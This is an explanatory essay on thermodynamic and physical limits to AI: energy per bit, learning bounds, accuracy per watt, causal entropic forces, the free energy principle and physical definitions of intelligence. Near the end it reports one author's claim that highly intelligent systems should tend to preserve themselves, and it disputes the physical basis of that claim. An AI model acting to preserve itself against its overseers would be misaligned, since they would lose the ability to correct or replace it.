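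The more damaging replies came from commenters who accepted the physics but denied that it matters. One accepted all of Cannell's technical claims but thought them nowhere near sufficient for conclusions about takeoff. Another pointed out that a server as capable as a person could use a thousand times the brain's power and still cost less to run than the minimum wage. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 10 kilowatts costs a dollar an hour. Efficiency per watt also doesn't limit the total power available. Cannell calculated that the world's power supply could run 250 million human-level AIs at 20 kilowatts each, and agreed that chip production is by far the tighter bottleneck. He noted that energy efficiency matters more for robots, which have to carry their power supply. But an argument against rapid takeoff has to rest on chip production or the limits of algorithms, and we can infer very little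 about either from the energy used per bit.

### The Bekenstein bound

Some writers invoke an even more fundamental limit. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a maximum for the information that a region of space can hold. For a sphere of radius $R$ containing total energy $E$, the number of bits is at most

$$I \le \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $c$ the speed of light. Rao and Reddy (2026), in *Informational Frustration in Neural Manifolds*, suggest that scaling up neural networks will fail if a task demands more than the hardware can hold, and give "the Bekenstein bound of GPU memory" as an example. They offer no numbers, but the numbers are easy to supply. A one-kilogram device with a radius of 10 centimetres has an energy of $mc^2$, or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the bound is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. An AI chip has roughly 10¹² bits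 of memory. The slack is therefore a factor of about 10³⁰. If memory per chip doubled every year, it would take a century to get there, and the laws of chemistry would stop the trend long before, since ordinary matter cannot store a bit in much less than an atom. The bound is no constraint on AI.

### Is learning "bound by thermodynamics"?

In June 2026 Gill Verdon, the founder of the chip company Extropic, claimed that the rate of learning is "bound by thermodynamics". Taken literally, this is true of any learning that erases information, but the bound is very loose. An H100 draws 700 watts. At room temperature, Landauer's limit would allow 2.4 × 10²³ erasures per second on that power. If each 16-bit operation takes 20 erasures, the chip could perform about 10²² operations per second, and it actually performs about 10¹⁵. Engineers could speed up learning ten-million-fold on the same power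 before they reached the limit. Better algorithms could speed it up further without changing the energy used per operation.

Verdon could more easily defend a weaker claim, that electricity and cooling constrain how fast companies can train AI systems. But those constraints depend on power stations, budgets and chip design, which the second law does not determine. To defend the stronger claim, he would need to show that the physical limit on bits learned per joule is close to what present systems achieve.

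### Chips that use noise

Extropic's own hardware is a more concrete proposal. Conventional chips spend energy to keep thermal noise from disturbing their calculations, while a thermodynamic computer uses that noise to compute. Its designers build a circuit in which low-energy states are more likely than high-energy ones, choose the energies to represent a problem, and let thermal fluctuations move the circuit between states. Reading the circuit's state then gives a random sample from the distribution they wanted. This could suit AI because many AI methods need likely answers rather than a single exact one.

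IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reports that researchers from Extropic and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expect certain AI computations to become up to 10,000 times more efficient. Physics does not rule this out, since the gap between present chips and Landauer's limit is large enough for such a gain, and the 200-fold ceiling applies only to conventional designs. But the evidence so far consists of a described architecture and simulations, and a commercial chip seems years away. Another company in the field, Normal Computing, has produced a working chip, the CN101, presented in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) by ARIA, a British public agency that funds speculative research. That is real progress, but a working chip does not by itself show a 10,000-fold saving on a useful AI task.

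The claimed 10,000-fold saving also applies only to "certain AI computations", in this case sampling. If sampling accounted for half of the energy a system uses, a saving of that size would only halve the system's total energy use. Even if sampling accounted for 90 per cent, the total would fall only about tenfold. To get close to a 10,000-fold saving overall, researchers would have to redesign AI models so that nearly all of their work consists of sampling, and then show that the redesigned models are as capable as the ones they replace.

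## The energy cost of learning

Landauer's limit applies to every erased bit, whether or not the computer learns anything. Physicists have also derived limits on learning itself, which relate the heat a system gives off to what it remembers, predicts or finds out about the world. Most of this theory describes small systems subject to thermal noise, and several of its assumptions don't hold for computer chips. A recent frontier training run also gave off about 10²³ times as much heat as the limits on learning require.

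### Memory that does not help prediction

*The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still et al., 2012) considers a physical system driven by a changing signal, such as a molecule in a fluctuating cell. At each step, the signal changes from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$ while the system stays in state $s_t$. This takes work because the same state now has a different energy. The system then relaxes towards its new equilibrium and gives off heat. Its state carries a memory of past signals, some of which may help to predict the next one.

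The free energy in this argument is the system's average energy minus $k_B T$ times the entropy of its state given the signal. The work done when the signal changes equals the change in average energy. Subtracting the change in free energy gives the part of the work that is lost for good, and the energy terms cancel:

$$\frac{\langle W_{\text{lost}} \rangle}{k_B T} = H[s_t \mid x_{t+1}] - H[s_t \mid x_t] = I[s_t; x_t] - I[s_t; x_{t+1}]$$

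Here $I$ is mutual information in nats. The first term on the right is the information in the system's memory about the current signal, and the second is the information in that memory about the next signal. The difference is the remembered information that doesn't help predict the next signal, which Still and colleagues call "nostalgia".

Suppose the signal is a bit that keeps its value three times in four and flips otherwise, and the system stores the current value perfectly, using 1 bit of memory. Knowing the current value still leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the next one, so only 0.189 bits of the memory are predictive. The other 0.811 bits are nostalgia, which corresponds to about 2.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of dissipated energy at room temperature. If the signal never changed, this dissipation would be zero. If each value were a fair coin toss, the whole bit would be nostalgia.

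This equality covers only the work lost at the moment the signal changes. The system loses more as it relaxes, so nostalgia sets only a minimum on the loss over a whole process. Quenneville and Sivak (2018) found in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems* that simple models reach this minimum when the signal changes very slowly. When it changes faster, nostalgia accounts for only part of the loss.

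Still and colleagues concluded that any system with a memory must be predictive to be as energy-efficient as possible. But they assumed that the system doesn't affect the signal, and their conclusion can fail if it does. In *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose actions influence what they observe next. They proved that in some environments an agent that remembers everything useful for prediction can't extract as much energy as one that forgets some of it. idw's *The price of remembering* (2026) gives the example of a robot that opens a door and then forgets how hard it pushed, although remembering would help it predict how the door will move.

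Forgetting can save an agent energy. Suppose the environment takes whatever bit the agent sends, flips it one time in four, and sends it back. If the agent keeps a record of what it sent, the reply adds 0.811 bits of new uncertainty, which takes work to clear every round. If the agent sends a random bit and keeps no record, the reply is exactly as random as the bit it sent, so the agent can send it again without doing any work. A record would have let the agent guess the reply correctly three times in four, but it would have used more energy than it saved.

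So the link between prediction and efficiency is secure only for passive observers, which include models pretraining on a fixed body of text but not models that learn from the results of their own actions.

### The entropy cost of learning a label

Nostalgia relates wasted energy to the useless information a system remembers. In *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, Goldt and Seifert (2016) studied how much entropy a system must produce to learn useful information. They modelled a single neuron with $N$ adjustable connection strengths, or weights, that learns to give each of $P$ input patterns a randomly chosen yes-or-no label. Each weight behaves like a particle on a spring in a warm fluid. The spring pulls it towards zero, thermal noise jostles it, and a "learning force" pushes it in the direction the examples favour.

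They proved a limit on what such a neuron can learn. If its prediction for pattern $j$ carries $I_j$ nats of information about the true label, then at temperature $T$

$$I_1 + I_2 + \dots + I_P \le \frac{1}{k_B} \sum_{n} \left( \Delta S_n + \frac{Q_n}{T} \right)$$

$\Delta S_n$ is the increase in the entropy of weight $n$ and $Q_n$ is the heat it gives off. The right-hand side is the total entropy that the weights produce, in units of $k_B$, so a learner can't gain more information than the entropy it produces. Goldt and Seifert define learning efficiency as the information gained divided by the entropy produced, which is at most 1.

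A neuron with one weight and one label can learn at most 0.69 nats (one bit). Suppose the learning force is strong enough to shift the weight by three standard deviations of its thermal jitter. By Goldt and Seifert's formula, switching the force on all at once releases 4.5 $k_B T$ of heat, while raising it gradually over 100 relaxation times releases only 0.09 $k_B T$. A weaker force also releases less heat, but the neuron learns less. For a neuron with many weights and patterns, Goldt and Seifert studied Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends should fire together. Its efficiency stayed below 1 however slowly the neuron learned.

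### What a training run has in common with these models

A training run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, meets only some of the assumptions behind these results.

| Assumption | Made by | Does GPU training meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings have a steady temperature | Both | Roughly |
| The learner doesn't influence its data | Both | Yes for fixed text, no if the model learns from its own attempts |
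| The learner starts in thermal equilibrium | Both | No, software sets the initial weights |
| Thermal noise moves the learner's state towards equilibrium | Both | No, circuits protect the stored weights from noise |
| Updates don't depend on the learner's predictions | Goldt and Seifert | No, gradient descent works by correcting prediction errors |

The assumption about thermal noise matters most. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) points out that the derivation by Still and colleagues is valid only if the system's free energy falls as it relaxes. That is reasonable for a molecule, but a weight on a GPU is a number in digital memory that changes because a clock and a power supply drive a calculation. It has no equilibrium value to drift towards. Physicists could apply similar theory to the chip's transistors, but the bound would then use the entropy of the whole machine,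 and nearly all of that entropy has little to do with what the model learned.

*Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (2023) calls Landauer's bound "almost useless" for analysing real computers, because they have to finish on time and run far from equilibrium. It argues that stochastic thermodynamics, the modern theory of small fluctuating systems, could supply better tools. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026) begin this work in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*. They estimate the minimum energy needed to fit a simple linear model, both exactly and by a form of gradient descent, using the floating-point numbers that real computers use. They also derive the best training set size when demand for the model's predictions depends on their accuracy. This is closer to real machine learning, though linear regression is one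 of the simplest cases.

### Bits learned per joule

In February 2026, Koichi Takahashi and Yusuke Hayashi tried to turn this theory into a standard for measuring AI systems. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, they propose one measure for learning and another for control.

For learning, they suppose that a variable $Z$ describes the environment, for example the hidden settings of a simulated world. The agent's experience $X$ depends on $Z$, and learning from it changes the agent's internal state from $W^{\text{pre}}$ to $W^{\text{post}}$. The measure is the number of new bits about $Z$ in the agent's state, divided by the energy used:

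$$\eta = \frac{I(W^{\text{post}}; Z \mid W^{\text{pre}})}{E}$$

Takahashi and Hayashi call this "thermodynamic epiplexity per joule", after epiplexity, the structure that a learner with limited compute can extract from data. Conditioning on $W^{\text{pre}}$ excludes information the agent already had.

Their measure of control is "empowerment per joule". Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its later observations. A robot arm that can reliably reach any of eight distinguishable positions has three bits of empowerment. If it uses 30 joules on average to reach one, its empowerment per joule is 0.1 bits.

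The limit on learning follows in three steps. The agent learns about $Z$ only through $X$, so it can't gain more information about $Z$ than about $X$. An inequality adapted from Goldt and Seifert then bounds the information gained about $X$ by the entropy produced. Finally, Takahashi and Hayashi assume a closed cycle, in which the agent reuses its memory and the memory's entropy returns to the same level after each episode. Only the heat $Q$ is then left in the bound:

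$$I(W^{\text{post}}; Z \mid W^{\text{pre}}) \le \frac{Q}{k_B T \ln 2}$$

At room temperature this allows about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, which is Landauer's limit. They suggest a ceiling of similar size for control but don't prove it.

The second step is the weakest when applied to AI. Goldt and Seifert proved their result for a simple neuron and learning rules without feedback. Takahashi and Hayashi restate it for a much broader class of learners, but acknowledge that its exact form depends on the modelling assumptions. It isn't obvious that a GPU meets these assumptions.

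They also show how the limit can fail if the calculation leaves out the energy needed to blank the agent's memory. Suppose that $Z$ is $n$ bits long and the agent starts with $n$ bits of blank memory, all zeros. For every 1 in $Z$, the agent flips the matching memory bit, so the memory becomes a copy of $Z$. Repeating the operation would blank the memory again, so it is reversible and can in principle release arbitrarily little heat if it runs slowly enough. The agent has then learned $n$ bits using almost no energy, and the number of bits learned per joule has no upper limit.

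The missing cost is the energy needed to blank the memory, which is at least $n k_B T \ln 2$ for $n$ used bits. Including it restores the limit. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore insist that any comparison must state which energy costs it includes. Their construction also shows that the unavoidable energy cost comes from reusing memory rather than from learning itself.

The measure is hard to apply to language models because nobody can specify $Z$ for the world that text describes. Takahashi and Hayashi suggest using improvements in compression instead, and give an example with two Pythia models, which have 410 million and 1 billion parameters. On a word-prediction test, the larger model needs 0.45 fewer bits per token, so it would save 4.5 × 10⁸ bits over a billion tokens. It took about 4.4 × 10⁹ more joules to train, which gives 0.1 bits per joule.

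However, the choice of a billion tokens is arbitrary. With a trillion tokens, the same two models would score 100 bits per joule. The figure can be useful for comparing systems under the same conventions, but the gap between it and 3.5 × 10²⁰ is meaningless because the two numbers are for different kinds of bits.

The pair also argue, more speculatively, that the closed-cycle limit rules out unbounded gains from an AI improving its own efficiency. Better algorithms, reversible hardware and quantum computers could approach the limit but not pass it, although the AI could still grow by acquiring more energy and chips. They admit that this doesn't directly constrain near-term AI, because current systems are many orders of magnitude from the limit.

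Even in the distant future, the ceiling would apply only to bits learned about an environment, and capability can grow without them. For example, a system that finds a proof from axioms it already has learns nothing new about $Z$.

### The slack in a real training run

Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters and stores about three bits in each, or 3 × 10¹² bits in all. Writing those bits into used memory at room temperature costs at least

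$$3 \times 10^{12} \times 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ J} \approx 10^{-8} \text{ J}$$

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours, or 1.1 × 10¹⁵ joules. The estimate starts from 246 million hours of H100 use and adjusts for other hardware, cooling and the chips' average power draw. Epoch AI warns that the number of hours is quite uncertain because it relies on vague public statements. But the slack is about 10²³, so an error of a factor of ten in either number would hardly matter.

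This slack is the product of two factors. Running at full speed for 246 million hours, H100s would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 3 × 10¹⁴ operations for each stored bit, and each operation uses about 440 million times $k_B T \ln 2$. Better hardware can reduce only the 440 million. The larger factor, 3 × 10¹⁴, depends on how efficiently the training algorithm turns arithmetic into knowledge, and thermodynamics does not predict how far researchers can reduce it.

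The final training run also uses only part of the energy needed to develop a model. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development compute at each of three AI companies, with most of the rest going to experiments and unreleased models. The power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year.

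### Watts per intelligence in theory

Elija Perrier, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, has tried to connect physical limits to task performance. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, defines intelligence $I$ as a weighted sum of scores on a fixed list of tasks, and efficiency as power divided by $I$, so lower is better. The argument then needs two premises. The first is that a system performing $N$ irreversible bit operations uses $F N k_B T \ln 2$ of energy, where $F$ is the overhead of real hardware. The second is that intelligence is at most proportional to irreversible operations, $I \le \alpha N$. For a system running for time $\tau$, it follows that

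$$\frac{\text{power}}{I} \ge \frac{F k_B T \ln 2}{\alpha \tau}$$

The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. Perrier justifies it by saying that planning involves imagining several futures and then merging or discarding them, which overwrites memory. But Bennett's result on reversible computing applies to planning too, so a system could in principle score just as well with far fewer irreversible operations. Nobody has measured $\alpha$, and it goes up if a better algorithm gets the same score from fewer operations, so the inequality doesn't rule out any particular improvement. Perrier acknowledges that the link between intelligence and irreversibility is an assumption and that it is unclear how widely it holds.

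*Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026) considers reusable structures, such as trained weights, that reduce the energy needed for a class of tasks. In a model where solving a task means searching through possible programs, a structure must contain at least about $\log_2 \Gamma$ bits of information about the tasks to speed them up by a factor of $\Gamma$. A millionfold speed-up thus requires at least about 20 bits. Storing those bits uses energy, so the structure saves energy overall only after enough use.

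The general point about recovering the energy used in learning is right, but the physical minimum for storing 20 bits is only 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Real recovery times depend on how much energy systems actually use. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours to respond to a 100-word message. At that rate, the energy used to train Grok 4 would be enough for about 500 billion responses.

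### Intelligence per watt in practice

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured efficiency directly by dividing models' average accuracy by the chips' average power draw, which they read every 50 milliseconds. They tested more than 20 models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation, using eight kinds of chip and about a million queries. Half the queries were real messages to ChatGPT, and nearly all the rest were reasoning problems. For the chat messages, another model judged whether each answer was at least as good as a much larger model's. The other questions had known answers.

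| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best local model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Chip | Quadro RTX 6000 | RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Queries answered successfully | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.00180 | 0.00418 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, doubling about every ten months. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. The 3.1 is the rise in the success rate from 23.2 to 71.3 per cent, and the 1.7 matches a fall in power from about 290 to 170 watts. On the same queries, accuracy can rise by at most another factor of 1.4 before it reaches 100 per cent, so the trend can't continue for long unless power falls much faster.

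Accuracy per watt also ignores how long an answer takes. Accuracy per joule, which accounts for that time, rose 18-fold because newer chips were faster and used less power. Efficiency also depends on how people run the chips. Processing 64 queries together on cloud hardware gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule as processing them one at a time.

A ratio of accuracy to power can rank a useless system above a useful one. One of the tests has ten answer options per question, so random guessing scores 10 per cent. A one-milliwatt circuit that guessed would achieve an accuracy per watt of 100, about 24,000 times the figure for the best system in the table. The ratio is informative only for comparing systems that are good enough for the task. It also covers only the energy used to answer queries, not to train the system.

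Thermodynamic theories of learning seem to have contributed very little to the measured trend. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute it to better training methods, models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, faster memory and specialised arithmetic circuits. None of these depends on a theorem about nostalgia or entropy production. They also cite a finding that the energy efficiency of computers doubled every year and a half from 1946 to 2009, a trend that began 15 years before Landauer's paper. More recently, Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had improved by 40 per cent a year, broadly in line with the longer trend.

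These measured rates don't predict capability on their own. According to Ostrovsky, models of a given capability are rapidly becoming cheaper to train and run, but total energy use keeps rising because companies build much larger models and more people use them.

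## Free energy, entropic forces and proposed physical laws of intelligence

Measures such as accuracy per watt take a task score as given and relate it to the energy used. Some physicists and computer scientists go further and claim that physics can explain what intelligence is. One well-known proposal is the causal entropic force, which pushes a system towards states with many possible futures. Another is the free energy principle, according to which any system that persists acts as if to avoid surprise. Several newer papers define intelligence as a ratio of physical quantities. The evidence for these theories comes mostly from toy systems, and so far it doesn't help forecast how capable AI will become.

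### A force towards open futures

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its molecules have more possible arrangements when it is slack. Physicists call this an entropic force and write it as $F = T\,\nabla S$, the temperature times the slope of the entropy. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, replaced the entropy of the present state with the entropy of the paths that the system might take over the next $\tau$ seconds:

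$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B \int \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\, \ln \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\; \mathcal{D}x(t)$$

$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\, \nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\Big|_{X_0}$$

The integral runs over every path $x(t)$ that starts from the present state. The force has two free parameters. The horizon $\tau$ sets how far into the future the paths extend, and the "causal path temperature" $T_c$ sets the strength of the force.

Suppose a walker on a row of five squares steps left or right with equal probability, except that at either end it can only step inwards. Over two steps, the path entropy is 2 bits from the middle square, 1.5 bits from the squares next to it and 1 bit from the ends. The force therefore pushes the walker towards the middle, where it has the most options. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets the idea more modestly, as an assumption about what an observer knows. It treats every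 available future path as equally likely, so the chance that an agent moves to a given state is proportional to the number of paths available from that state.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. In one, a particle in a box moved to the centre. In another, a cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it, although the force acted only on the cart. The upright position has more possible futures because the pole can easily fall from it to any other angle.

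The other two simulations imitated tests that biologists give to animals. In the tool puzzle, a disc too large to enter a tube freed a small disc inside it by knocking another small disc into the tube. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments pulled an object within reach of both by pushing down on the two ends of a string at the same time. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that such forces might be the basis of a "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour. Journalists went further: according to Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), a single equation could describe intelligence, and Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* presented the theory as an explanation of how a world-dominating superintelligence might arise.

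### What the simulations were given

Wissner-Gross and Freer chose which objects the force would act on. In the cooperation puzzle, they also set the masses and drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone, and placed the discs so that success required coordinated timing. A commenter on a LessWrong post, also called *Causal Entropic Forces*, objected that the discs became a hand, a tool and a piece of food only because people labelled them that way after seeing where they went. The commenter argued that any program that maximises some quantity will solve some problems, so it isn't very significant that this one did.

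The simulations also started with a complete model of their own world, which the program needed because the force depends on all possible futures. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real agent could sample futures from a learned model. But then the causal entropic force is a rule for planning with a world model the agent already has, and learning that model is much of what makes capable AI hard to build.

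Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, raises the more basic objection that the equation doesn't produce the reported behaviour. If random noise is equally strong everywhere, each time step adds the same amount of entropy wherever the system is. The path entropy is then the same for every starting state, so its slope is zero. In the five-square example, if a walker who steps into a wall bounces back and stays on the same square, every step now has two possible outcomes on every square. The path entropy is 2 bits everywhere, and the force vanishes. In the simulations, objects bounced elastically off the walls and the noise was the same everywhere, so Kappen concludes that the equation can't explain the particle in the box or the balanced pole. It might explain the two puzzles if some variables were hidden, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't mention this condition. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys.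 Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, adds that a simpler model had produced the main relations a decade earlier.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that the physics was made up, because real particles don't look ahead. Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, defends the paper on this point, arguing that physicists often learn something by asking what would follow from an invented rule. But Ball came to share their scepticism about a promotional video claiming that software from Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up, could "earn money trading stocks, without being told to do so". Ball wrote that Entropica should be judged on its ability to solve real problems. The most capable AI systems have since come from next-token prediction and reinforcement learning, not from causal entropic forces.

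Keeping options open may not be enough for intelligence. Winning a game or submitting a proof closes off possible futures, so an agent that only maximises its options has no reason to finish anything. The Go programs that had begun to beat people used Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves mainly by how often simulated games end in a win. Wissner-Gross and Freer nevertheless cite these programs as examples of maximising future game states.

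### Variational free energy

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed the free energy principle as a theory of the brain and later extended it to any system that maintains a boundary with its surroundings. The principle uses variational free energy, which is measured in bits or nats instead of joules. This quantity differs from the physical free energy in the thermodynamics of prediction and from the free energy in Bayesian learning theory.

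Suppose that an agent observes $o$, which has some hidden cause $s$. The agent has a model $p(o,s)$ of how causes and observations go together, and a belief $q(s)$ about the cause. The variational free energy is

$$F = \sum_s q(s) \ln \frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)}$$

$$\phantom{F} = -\ln p(o) + \sum_s q(s) \ln \frac{q(s)}{p(s \mid o)} \;\ge\; -\ln p(o)$$

The second line follows from $p(o,s) = p(s \mid o)\,p(o)$. The line's first term is the surprise of the observation, and its second is the KL divergence between the agent's belief and the correct belief given the observation. This divergence is never negative, so free energy can't be lower than surprise, and the two are equal when the belief is correct. The bound is useful because computing $p(o)$ exactly requires summing over every possible cause, which is often infeasible.

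For example, suppose somebody picks at random between a fair coin and a two-headed one, tosses it and gets heads. The probability of heads was three in four, so the surprise is 0.415 bits. An observer who still thinks the two coins equally likely has a free energy of 0.5 bits. The correct belief after seeing heads is that the coin is two-headed with probability two thirds, and adopting it lowers the free energy to 0.415 bits. Changing beliefs about this toss can't lower it further, but an agent can also improve its model or act to encounter less surprising observations.

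Pretraining a language model minimises variational free energy by definition, because a model that assigns a probability to the next token without any hidden causes has a free energy equal to its surprise. The free energy principle is therefore consistent with how engineers already train these models, but it doesn't predict how low the loss will go or what the model will be able to do.

### Can the principle be wrong?

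Critics object that no observation could refute the free energy principle. An early version of this objection was that an agent that avoids surprise should sit in a dark, silent room forever. Defenders answered that animals expect food and company, so they would soon find a dark room surprising. That answer is coherent, but a theorist could explain any behaviour in a similar way, by choosing a model under which it was unsurprising.

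Friston and other defenders reply that a principle isn't meant to be falsifiable. They compare it to the principle of stationary action in physics, which also predicts nothing until a physicist specifies the system. Experiments can test the process theories that researchers build on the principle. Predictive coding, for example, holds that neurons pass on the errors in their predictions. Recordings showing that neurons don't do this would refute predictive coding but not the free energy principle.

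This reply seems logically right, but it means that any forecast has to come from the process theory. Physicists accept the principle of stationary action because, once they specify the forces on a planet, they can use it to calculate the orbit very precisely. Nobody has yet specified a model for an AI system that lets us derive its benchmark scores.

According to Djordjevic's *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), Pezzulo, Parr and Friston argue that passive generative AI lacks the closed loop of action and perception that genuine understanding requires. But many language models now work as agents that run programs, see the results and try again, which is a closed loop in at least the ordinary sense. To turn the argument into a forecast, somebody would have to name a task that such agents will keep failing.

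### Active-inference agents

Active inference is the process theory most relevant to AI. In it, an agent favors actions with lower expected free energy, which are those it expects to lead to preferred outcomes or teach it something. Champion, Bonheme and Bowman describe intensive work to combine active inference with deep learning and tree search so that it can handle more complicated tasks.

Comparisons with other methods don't show a clear advantage for the free energy principle. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* tests three theories of behaviour that don't rely on rewards, in settings where the agent can see everything. It finds that minimising free energy is equivalent to maximising reward in certain cases. In those cases, good results would support ordinary reinforcement learning equally well. It also finds that agents that follow the free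 energy principle or maximise empowerment tend to settle into a small repertoire of behaviour.

*AXIOM* (2025) presents a more ambitious agent, designed to learn simple video games in minutes. One part of the agent divides the pixels on the screen into objects and adds new ones as they appear. Another identifies common kinds of motion, such as falling, sliding and bouncing. A third learns which interactions between objects matter, using the objects' states, the agent's actions and the rewards it receives. The agent updates its beliefs after every frame. The paper also introduces a benchmark, Gameworld 10k, which allows 10,000 interactions with each game.

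Learning from so little experience is valuable, but the agent starts with assumptions about objects that suit these games, and the same team built both the agent and the games. To show that active inference explains the fast learning, researchers would need to compare it with another learning method given the same assumptions. It is also unclear what the equivalent assumptions would be for mathematics or programming, which don't involve objects moving on a screen.

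### Work per unit of information

Peter Fagan, a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, proposes a physical definition of intelligence itself. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines it as

$$\chi = \frac{W_{\text{causal}}}{I_{\text{irr}}}$$

$W_{\text{causal}}$ is the work an agent's actions cause in its environment, compared with what would have happened if it had stayed passive. $I_{\text{irr}}$ is the information, in nats, that the agent processes irreversibly. Fagan also defines a "consciousness" score, with reversibly processed information in the denominator, and stresses that the score has nothing to do with subjective experience.

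The basic ratio favours large physical effects of any kind. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 3.4 × 10⁷ joules, so a one-bit controller that lights it would score about 50 million joules per nat. A system that proved a famous theorem might score almost nothing, because writing a proof moves very little energy. Fagan addresses this by adding a goal-directed version, which counts only work that serves a specified goal. But whoever specifies the goal then has to decide how much a proof is worth, which can't be determined from physics.

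The denominator is also hard to determine for a current AI system. An H100 at full power gives off about 1.7 × 10²³ nats of entropy per second. Counting only the bits lost in its arithmetic, at 20 per operation, gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ nats per second. The chip's score therefore changes by a factor of about ten million with the level of description. Fagan accepts that the score depends on this choice and proposes using the description that maximises the intelligence and consciousness scores.

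Fagan tests the theory on toy models, using substitutes for work and information. In one, a simulated network must retain past inputs, and a parameter $\lambda$ controls how much it dissipates. Fagan counts memory as work and calculates efficiency by dividing it by a quantity proportional to $\lambda$. Efficiency necessarily falls as $\lambda$ rises, because the divisor grows while memory stays about level and then declines.

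In another test, a set of oscillators and an idealised digital counter both identify the frequency of a signal perfectly, but the oscillators are about a thousand times more efficient. Fagan calculated the counter's efficiency from the number of times it resets, without measuring any hardware. In a further simulation, efficiency peaks close to the boundary between stable and chaotic behaviour, as expected. These results concern the direction of an effect or the rough location of a peak. Fagan did not predict a number in advance for any of them, and none involves a working AI model.

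Fagan also concludes, with AI safety in mind, that highly intelligent systems should tend to preserve themselves, because a system that damages its own internal structure has to rebuild it, which lowers its long-run score. But the minimum energy needed for rebuilding is tiny, about 10⁻⁸ joules for a trillion-parameter model. The real cost of retraining is enormous and could give an AI or its owner a reason to protect the model, but that cost doesn't come from the theorem.

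### Useful structure

Boris Djordjevic, the founder of 199 Biotechnologies, thinks that Fagan's ratio and bits-per-joule measures leave out something important. Crystals, hurricanes and flames all create or maintain order, but they aren't intelligent. Djordjevic therefore counts only "useful" structure, meaning what a system's internal state $M_t$ says about the future variables $Z^V_{t+\tau}$ that matter for its goals, beyond what its raw history of observations and actions $H_t$ already says:

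$$C_u = I(M_t;\, Z^V_{t+\tau} \mid H_t)$$

Learning efficiency is the gain in $C_u$ divided by the work dissipated. A trained model that has stopped learning has zero efficiency by this measure, so Djordjevic reports capability separately as "adaptive reach", the average success rate over a chosen range of environments. Adaptive reach is much like an ordinary benchmark score.

In a toy calculation that illustrates the definitions, agents see two random bits, only one of which determines the right action. One agent learns the rule, another memorises every combination, and a third remembers only the irrelevant bit.

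| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Assumed erasures | Useful bits per erasure | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| Memoriser of all combinations | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.54 |
| Memoriser of the irrelevant bit | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.00 |

The measure correctly gives the third agent no credit. But it gives the first two the same score for useful structure, even though one succeeds in nearly twice as many new environments. Those two differ in efficiency only because the larger memory is assumed to need three erasures per round instead of two.

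Djordjevic proposes training several kinds of model on the same hardware, estimating $C_u$, and checking whether it predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks better than parameter count, energy use or the total information learned. Djordjevic says the theory would be weaker if those simpler measures did better. This is a fair test, and researchers could run it now on small models whose tasks have known hidden variables. It would be more informative if it also compared $C_u$ with loss on held-out text, which forecasters already use. The test is harder to apply to large language models because nobody knows how to list the variables that matter. The paper reports no results from the proposed tests.

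### Storing answers or working them out

In *Information Physics of Intelligence*, Xu and Li (2025) ask when a system should store an answer and when it should compute it afresh. They define "derivation entropy" as a measure of the work needed to derive a result from what the system has already stored. They argue that retrieving a result takes less energy than computing it below a critical point, and more energy above it.

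The basic tradeoff between storing answers and computing them is real, and engineers could measure it on a current model by comparing the energy used to look up an answer with the energy used to generate it. A strong test would be to measure the energy of storage and computation separately, use those measurements to predict where the two methods use equal energy, and check the prediction.

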